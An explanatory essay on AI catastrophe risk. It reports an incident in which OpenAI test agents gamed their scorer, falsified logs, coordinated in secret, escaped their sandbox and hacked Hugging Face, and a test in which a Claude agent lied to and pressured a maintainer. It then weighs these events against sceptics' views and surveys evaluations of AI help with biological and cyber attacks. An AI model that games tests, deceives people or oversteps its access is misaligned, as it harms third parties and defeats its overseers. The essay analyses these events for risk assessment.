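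OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from their six days on the company's premises. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents developed a cheat within four hours that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, sometimes by tampering with logs. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of those agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

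The agents got onto the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, and reached the systems of other outside companies. According to Christiano, they gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running their evaluation.

Neither OpenAI nor the investigators concluded that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI said early on that the models had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) reported at the time that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI now describes the models' actions as misaligned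 with the goals of their assigned tasks. On all these accounts, the agents were pursuing a good test result in a way that nobody at OpenAI had intended.

The finding on motive deserves some caution. METR states in its report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, so the independent team did not examine how it developed. The team also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were fakes, which makes agents' records a less reliable guide to what the agents were trying to do.

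Christiano considers the July incident close to a rehearsal for a takeover. The agents found a forbidden way to get a high score, coordinated in secret, tried to falsify records and seized control of the systems that judged them. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his lectures, a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course. The main escalations would be that the agents saw humans as obstacles to overcome and aimed to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he said that this and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems with broader training might cause irreversible ones.

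Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was surprised by the incident despite years of work on such risks. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called it a major warning shot and possibly the last, because more capable agents might leave less evidence.

Other incidents in 2026 suggest that the behaviour is not limited to one model or company. They include those in Anthropic's three misconfigured tests and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, dozens more that METR's spring assessment documented across all the major AI companies, including Google and Meta. OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at one point impersonating an administrator. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that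 the company seems to have known for months before it said so. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of a Claude model, the agent posted malicious code online to complete its challenge, then encountered a person who maintained the software. It lied and invented a second identity to put social pressure on them. In Christiano's words, "It ran into humans as an obstacle." By his account, then, one of the two escalations missing at Hugging Face has occurred elsewhere, on a much smaller scale.

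### Misaligned agents or poor security

Many people draw a calmer conclusion from the same events. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, attributes the incidents more to flaws in oversight and engineering than to mysterious new capabilities. It recommends familiar remedies, such as properly isolated test environments and continuous monitoring of behaviour. It also notes that AI-enabled hacking has so far used traditional methods, which defenders already understand, but in faster or more sophisticated ways.

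The reports on the July incident give this reading a good deal of support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails the company uses on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a safeguard that could have alerted staff but had not applied it to this research.

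That conclusion comes from the company whose safeguards are in question, and it concerns agents that were not working under those safeguards. Agents that knew about such monitoring might have given up or hidden more carefully. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. It plans to change how it trains models, strengthen network protection, monitor the models' reasoning more closely and centralise its response to incidents.

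Poor isolation explains how the agents got out and why they could talk to one another, and poor monitoring explains why they went on for days. Neither explains why hundreds of agents put so much effort into deceiving a scorer, or why similar behaviour appeared at several companies. Christiano's account of training explains both, and it fits the test in Britain better, because the agent there had internet access by design. A defender of the security reading can answer that the model was running without its cyber safeguards, and that closer supervision could have stopped it sooner.

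Christiano's reading explains less well what the agents did not do. Hundreds of them had access they could have used for other purposes, yet investigators found that their main effort was directed at the scorer. Similarly, METR reported in the spring that it knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Christiano can reply that agents trained to seek high scores will seize power only when that helps the score, and that these agents were incapable of seizing it anyway. This reply is coherent, but it means that the absence of power-seeking today is only weak evidence against his theory, which makes the theory hard to test before the systems become dangerous.

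Both readings can be true of July, since a breach requires both an agent that attempts it and a barrier that fails. They differ over whether ordinary security practices will work as well against stronger agents. If they do, the tendency to cheat is a serious nuisance, but if stronger agents find ways around them, that tendency becomes more dangerous with each new model. Even the calmer reading depends on companies applying the practices they know about, which OpenAI did not do in the weeks when it had warning signs.

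A future incident could favour one side. If agents coordinated in secret for days under a company's full production safeguards, in an environment that outside experts had checked, ordinary practice would look inadequate. It would be more alarming still if agents kept computing power after their task ended, or resisted shutdown when doing so could no longer improve their score. That would suggest aims beyond the test and come close to the ambition that Christiano says was missing.

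The security reading would gain support if companies made repairs like those OpenAI has planned and incidents became rarer and smaller even as models grew much stronger. A fall in reported incidents would not be enough evidence by itself, because agents might have become better at hiding or companies less willing to disclose. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it.

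## The view that catastrophe is neither present nor near

Some of the people who blame the July incident on poor security also doubt that any existing AI system could threaten humanity, or that the next few years will produce one that could. Their reasons differ. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, has argued that AI may already have reached something like it. Yet he told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that people take seriously mostly because of science fiction, and he put it in the same category as an alien landing.

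Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their view does not depend on AI staying weak. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. Their original essay describes what they consider the median outcome, gives no probabilities and leaves out military AI. A reader could therefore accept their median and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%.

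### Why a better model changes the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from its effects on society. Developers must first turn the method into products, then people and firms must adopt them, and whole industries may have to reorganise before the largest effects appear. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses language models as an example. They led to AI code editors, which some individuals now use to make simple apps. The last stage, which has not happened yet, would be extremely personalised software.

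Each stage takes time for a different reason. Products develop slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered board games in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand trials on real roads. Adoption is slow where users cannot easily tell whether a product works. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Reorganisation can take longest. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics, and factories gained much from it only after their owners had redesigned them around production lines.

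The essay also cites a study of generative AI in the United States. In August 2024, 40% of adults used it, but this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The calculation is roughly

productivity gain = share of hours worked with AI × gain in those hours

and both ends of the range imply a gain of 25% in the hours when people use AI. If a new model doubled this to 50% overnight and nobody changed their habits, the national gain would rise to 1.75 points at most. The figures are more than two years old, but the same arithmetic applies to any technology whose benefits depend on people using it.

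### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this economic argument to catastrophe by adding a claim about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI would likewise need more than intelligence to take control. It would have to become more capable, turn that capability into power, and use that power in ways that people could not stop.

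People who fear superintelligence tend to think that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from acquiring power. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices, for example, can give it access to the payment system but not to staff records, cap each payment, and delay large transfers for a day so that someone can reverse them. These limits apply however capable the agent is, unless it can hack its way past them or persuade an employee to lift them.

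Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they make a similar prediction about forecasting events such as elections. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at both. The prediction about persuasion is narrow. They discount an experiment in which participants gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. By this standard, a model that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute their prediction, though it should make them less confident in it. They made no similar prediction about hacking, which is a more direct way past the invoice agent's limits.

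This account of power leads them to favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over restricting who may have powerful AI. A hospital with offline backups will recover sooner from a cyberattack whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway agent. Restriction helps only while it works, and it concentrates power in the few organisations that keep access. In *At a glance*, the summary of an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

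### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the argument in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They consider the summer's events mainly a security matter and think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they reject the idea that AI companies need only apply 30-year-old security practices. In their view, controlling agents is an unsolved problem that will stay manageable only if companies and governments invest in it.

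They also admit to several mistakes. In 2025 they had written that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They now say that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed its jaggedness, the tendency to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. These admissions affect the core of the argument, because the 2025 essay relied partly on market pressure. It argued that poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense, but customers can't exert that pressure on an agent that is still being tested internally.

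Kapoor and Narayanan think other parts of their framework have held up, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis. Agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. This is some evidence that society gets warnings before a disaster. But outsiders can count only detected incidents, so the count would leave out agents that hid well. The companies were also slow to notice the warnings. OpenAI missed signs for weeks, and Anthropic found its three cases only when it went back to look.

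The most important qualification to this view concerns automated AI research. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They still expect society to transform only as fast as people and organisations change. Christiano, by contrast, puts the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two thirds. Evidence about automated research should therefore change both sides' views more than another incident like July's would.

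### Whether language models can go much further

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and LeCun has long argued that this cannot give them the understanding of the physical world, the lasting memory or the ability to plan that even a cat has. He expects human-level AI to need a different design.

One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece builds on those before it. If every step carries a probability e of an error from which the model cannot recover, the chance of completing n steps correctly is

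P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the model completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. An agent that can test its work may repair many of its errors. If it fixes 99 in 100, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to about 90%.

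This fits METR's finding in the spring that agents could complete long software projects when progress was easy to check. That finding refutes the idea that systems built on language models cannot sustain long work, but not LeCun's broader claim about human-level intelligence, because writing software barely tests a system's grasp of the physical world. Developers also now add a great deal of training beyond text prediction, so he could be right about pure language models and wrong about the systems developed from them. Even if he is right about intelligence, that would not settle the question of safety, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a good understanding of the physical world to do so.

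Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, argues that AI systems do well on problems similar to those in their training data but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones, so rising benchmark scores overstate how reliable they would be in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the American bar exam to illustrate a related problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which suits language models, and is a poor measure of the skills lawyers use at work.

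The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. Their findings support Marcus but rest on only two case studies. But systems improved steeply within a year on the benchmark of freelance jobs that Christiano cites, which is much closer to ordinary employment than an exam is. They still fail about six in ten of those jobs, and a freelancer who failed that often would be considered unreliable. Marcus may be right about how reliable these systems are today while underestimating how fast that is changing.

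An AI system's unreliability does not always make people safer. It hampers a long secret plan much more than it hampers an attacker who can keep trying, and it adds to the danger when a hospital or power grid depends on the system.

### The complaint about distraction

Some sceptics also think that talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention from AI's more immediate effects, and that it could lead to rules that favour giant companies over smaller competitors, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. For example, if every developer had to pay $5 million a year for safety audits, the cost would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million. TVW also quotes LeCun's view that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will mediate all the information people receive.

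Other critics object to who defines the problem. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the public has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate, and that industry insiders who praise AI and those who fear it both advertise its power. It cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about whom the news media treat as experts. In ABC News's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University says the media hype existential risk out of proportion to its likelihood.

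Bender's point has some merit, because knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how governments or hospitals would respond to an attack. But a company's motives cannot show whether its warning is true, and some of the warnings come from people outside the companies. Legislators can also reduce the burden of rules on small firms by exempting developers below a certain size.

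The usual reply to the worry about distraction is that people can pursue both concerns. The philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that society needs to think about all of AI's impacts all of the time, because its effects on the economy, politics and information are too entangled to study separately. Narayanan and Kapoor's position leaves room for this. As a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out, their argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers. The two concerns can still compete for limited legislative time, but they compete less when one measure serves both, as a duty to report serious incidents would.

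### Harm that needs no market

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy within a few years, or that people will have handed it most important decisions, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt a catastrophe. No customer had adopted the internal research model that did most of the damage in July; a developer willing to run it with reduced safeguards was enough.

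Software has spread without anyone's consent before. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) recalls the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988. It infected some 6,000 computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of something far worse. He said that swarming agents could become capable of seizing the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months, if companies did not put more time into safeguards (*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, ABC News, 2026). This is a forecast, and Amodei has an interest in how people see the technology, but slow adoption would do nothing to prevent such an event.

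Attackers don't have to wait for the market to adopt AI, because they have no regulator to satisfy and no workforce to retrain. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for spreading AI widely, which would also put it within reach of more attackers.

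The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can suffice without alignment. The dispute over control matters more here, because if agents become good enough at defeating controls, limits on what they may do will protect people only when the agents are disposed to respect them.

Sceptics can reply that access to a powerful model does not by itself give anyone power over the world. Kapoor and Narayanan consider cyberattack an urgent danger because agents can carry it out on their own, which they think sets it apart from other risks. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify each specific danger and build defences against it. Casper gives them some support on closed models, saying that a developer that used every available layer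 of protection could make a model very, though not perfectly, secure against misuse.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, makes a similar argument. It doubts that AI agents act on motives of their own, but grants that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Its two authors expect, based on their long experience of environmental debates, that new risks will look much like old ones and that the remedies will be less sweeping than either side supposes.

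This reply is strongest where defenders can act quickly. But defences are also subject to the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If a new way of breaking into hospital computers reaches criminals within a month, but half of all hospitals take three years to install the fix, slow adoption prolongs the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem, and want investment in turning control research into usable tools and getting organisations to adopt them. They also concede that better agents might plausibly give attackers the advantage in cybersecurity. Their framework is therefore more reassuring about harm from the ordinary use of AI than about an escaped agent or a determined attacker.

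### What the sceptics would still do

People who doubt that catastrophe is near can still support precautions. The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times that warned against panic also calls on the US Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, and to clarify who is liable when a model harms third parties. It recommends more money for alignment research and for government testing of high-risk models, stronger protection for critical infrastructure, and making defensive technology available to as many legitimate users as possible. Kapoor and Narayanan would also make companies liable for what their AI agents do. They support defences against biological and military risks, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

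People who are far more worried would support much of this. Christiano's proposals, as he and Wiblin present them, include transparency and shared safety standards, and METR wants companies to log and investigate incidents systematically. The two sides differ more in their priorities than in the measures they propose. Kapoor and Narayanan think an extra dollar would achieve more spent on controlling agents than on aligning them, whereas Christiano runs a centre working on alignment methods in case today's methods fail.

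The two sides also disagree about when to slow down. Christiano thinks developers should probably do so now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan see governance standards as a key way to pace development, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capabilities if companies and governments invest in it. Strict standards might delay a company's next model as effectively as a deliberate slowdown, but only once they exist and someone can enforce them.

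## What is known about AI help with weapons and cyberattacks today

An AI system that could not take control of anything might still help people cause a catastrophe. The people would supply the aim and much of the judgement and stealth that current agents lack, so these weaknesses are less reassuring about misuse than about loss of control. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they have. A chatbot that only repeats a textbook provides almost none. The evidence of uplift is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

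### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of AI help with biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

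The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with these models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, with only nine successes in total, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures). In the internet group, where five people succeeded and 71 did not, doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

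Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The interval includes 1, so the AI models may have made no difference. Its upper end makes a tenfold gain per task look very unlikely, but a smaller gain that would still matter is possible. This analysis deserves less weight than the main measure because the researchers turned to it only after seeing how low completion rates were.

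The gain for a whole project can be smaller than the gains on its individual tasks would suggest. If three independent steps each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become nearly three times as likely. The model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32 times as likely, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. One probable reason is that people who complete one step tend to be those who would have completed the next anyway.

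The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. But when participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. At growing cells, heavy users of the models did no better than light users, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Part of the difficulty was manual skill, which video can demonstrate better than text. Participants probably also had trouble recognising bad advice. If so, a person with some training might gain more from AI than a complete beginner.

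The trial also left out parts of a real weapons project. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one working process. But the trial may understate how much AI can help, because it used models from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours' training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than those tested.

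### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has separate thresholds for AI help with known types of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). The company judges that its models have reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The two judgements call for different evidence. With a known weapon, assessors can compare a model's answers with what specialists already know. Good answers do not prove that a novice could act on them, but a cautious company may treat the threshold as reached because it cannot rule that out. Bengio and colleagues say that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for this reason. Evidence from people doing physical laboratory work is much scarcer. Hong and colleagues describe the few earlier studies, including one by Anthropic, as very small, short or both. The CB-1 judgement is compatible with their own result, because a model's answers can be good enough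 to worry its developer even if the model has not made much measurable difference to beginners.

When a weapon is novel, assessors have no known correct answers to test a model against, so they have to rely on how well it does at open-ended research and on experts' opinion of its ideas. The judgement that models fall short of CB-2 is thus an inability argument. It rests on what models cannot yet do, so it will weaken as they become better scientists. Kapoor and colleagues reported that leading agents failed at open-ended AI research, which gives the judgement some indirect support, though from a different field.

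RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* goes further, concluding that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. It bases this on examples of models' guidance. The laboratory trial is a reason for caution about that inference, because participants with access to capable models still mostly failed. But the trial does not refute RAND's conclusion, because a motivated user might be better trained and more persistent than a paid undergraduate working four hours a day.

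Casper, co-author of the Belfer Center paper, told the Harvard Gazette that biological and chemical terrorism is more uncertain than cyberattack because there is less open research on it and no major incident so far. He said that someone had consulted AI models about making toxic chemicals in connection with an attack in India. That is evidence that people with violent aims try to use AI to make such weapons, but it does not show whether they got anything from the models that they could not have found elsewhere. Casper acknowledges that nobody knows how much help a determined user could get.

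### A simulated attack on a company network

In cybersecurity, researchers can test much more of the task directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model completed an average of 16.

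A month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. AISI notes that ability can jump without a new model release, so even a careful test of a named model can be out of date within weeks.

An attacker who can try several times would have a higher chance of success than these rates, which are for a single attempt. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds three times in ten has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, and one that succeeds six times in ten has a 97% chance. A failed attempt in the simulation uses only computing power, but in a real company it might set off an alarm, and staff could then block the way in before the attacker tries again.

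The simulation is also easier to attack than a well-defended network because it begins with the attacker already inside, no security team is watching, and it lacks much of the defensive software that companies often use. Its designers also made sure that a route to full control existed, whereas a real network may not contain one. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human guidance once someone had given it access, but that the test cannot establish whether it could attack well-defended ones. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* also warns about inferring real-world performance from artificial tests.

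These limits are only partly reassuring, because many real organisations are small and poorly defended. The July attack on Hugging Face also showed that agents could get into the systems of real technology companies without being asked to by their testers. AISI is building new simulations with active defences, which should give a better idea of how much those defences help.

### What "Critical" means for GPT-6 Astra

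On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of cyber capability that it calls Critical, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
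- It can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no repair exists when an attacker first uses it.

OpenAI's evidence fits the first condition better. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for developing exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

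These were real products, so the evidence avoids one weakness of the simulated network, whose designers had planted the flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, supports the same conclusion. The model's success rate was 63% on the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% on the medium ones, up from 15%.

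Breaking into a browser is an important step in attacking an organisation, but an intruder must still reach the right machines and avoid being caught. None of these tests measured a complete attack against a large organisation with an active security team. "Critical" describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, not how often people will use it to cause serious harm, which depends partly on who gets access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied a broad release of Astra two days later, with stronger protections. The company initially gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

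### How restricted abilities spread

The Belfer Center paper is a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out what caused it. Casper expects the worst attacks to come through open-weight or poorly safeguarded models because the developer of a closed model can obstruct attackers in many ways. The developer can filter dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor conversations, and ban users who keep asking about hazards.

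The number of layers matters because each one sometimes fails. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. If someone made ten such attempts and their outcomes were independent, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one would succeed. A developer that monitors its users has a good chance of noticing the refused attempts and closing the account.

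When someone misuses an open-weight model, nobody is in a position to notice. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove that training, and many do. Casper says that Hugging Face has some 15,000 publicly available models that people have altered with the aim of stopping them from refusing any harmful request. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a release reaches every kind of user at once, from hobbyists to hostile states, and that the developer cannot choose to exclude some of them. It therefore suggests that developers of open models may need lower capability thresholds than developers of closed ones. It also says that openness lets a large community help find threats, which could perhaps allow those thresholds to rise over time.

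Open models have usually been slightly weaker than the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them on the same cyber tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February on short tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on simulated networks. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

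This lag limits what a company can achieve by restricting its own model. Suppose a developer finishes a model with a dangerous new ability in April and lets only trusted defenders use it. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model with the same ability would appear between August and November, even if the restricted model never leaked. The restriction would still be worthwhile if defenders used those months to repair their systems. For this reason, AISI describes the lag as preparation time. It also notes that a developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it.

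The estimate also depends on what counts as catching up. In July, when Moonshot AI was about to release the weights of its model Kimi K3, AISI tested the model with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag looks very short by that measure, but Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the leading models managed for about half of the flaws. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of these tasks.

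The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert thinks an open model, GLM-5.3, has since reached the level of Mythos Preview (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He recalls that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he argued that there was little public evidence of much change. He had inferred that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Then, in what people called "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software was disclosed, and there were more reports of hacks. At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and noted that he is not a cybersecurity expert.

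A rise in disclosed flaws can mean that defences are improving, because defenders may have found and repaired those flaws. But it can also give attackers a list of weaknesses in every system whose owner is slow to install the repairs. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believe nobody can now confine powerful offensive cyber abilities to well-meaning users.

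AISI's measurements cover only cyber abilities, and it warns against applying them to other fields. In biology, the lag between closed and open models might be longer or shorter. Casper uses a lag of about six months for AI in general, and therefore expected an open model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

### From capability to mass harm

A capable and widely available model still does not amount to a catastrophe. Someone must want to cause one, acquire the skill, obtain the materials or access, and get past the defences. A simple formula shows how these conditions combine:

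successful attacks per year = N × s × m × (1 − d)

N is the number of serious attempts each year, s is the chance that the attackers have enough skill, m is the chance that skilled attackers obtain what they need, and d is the chance that defenders stop them.

In an example with invented figures, people make 20 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of sufficient skill and a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, and defences stop 90% of the remaining attacks. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.01 a year, or one in a century. If AI doubles the chance of sufficient skill, the rate becomes one in 50 years. If twice as many people also try because attacks are easier, it becomes one in 25 years. If defenders then use AI to stop 95% of attacks instead of 90%, it falls back to one in 50 years. Modest uplift can therefore raise the risk a great deal when it affects several conditions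 at once, and a single improvement in defence can cancel much of the increase.

Few people intend mass murder, and AI does not directly change that. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operations, and notes that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Better recruitment could still raise the number of attempts. Terrorists' preference for cheap tools is also less reassuring as AI itself becomes cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model from the previous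 winter and $46 with GLM-5.2.

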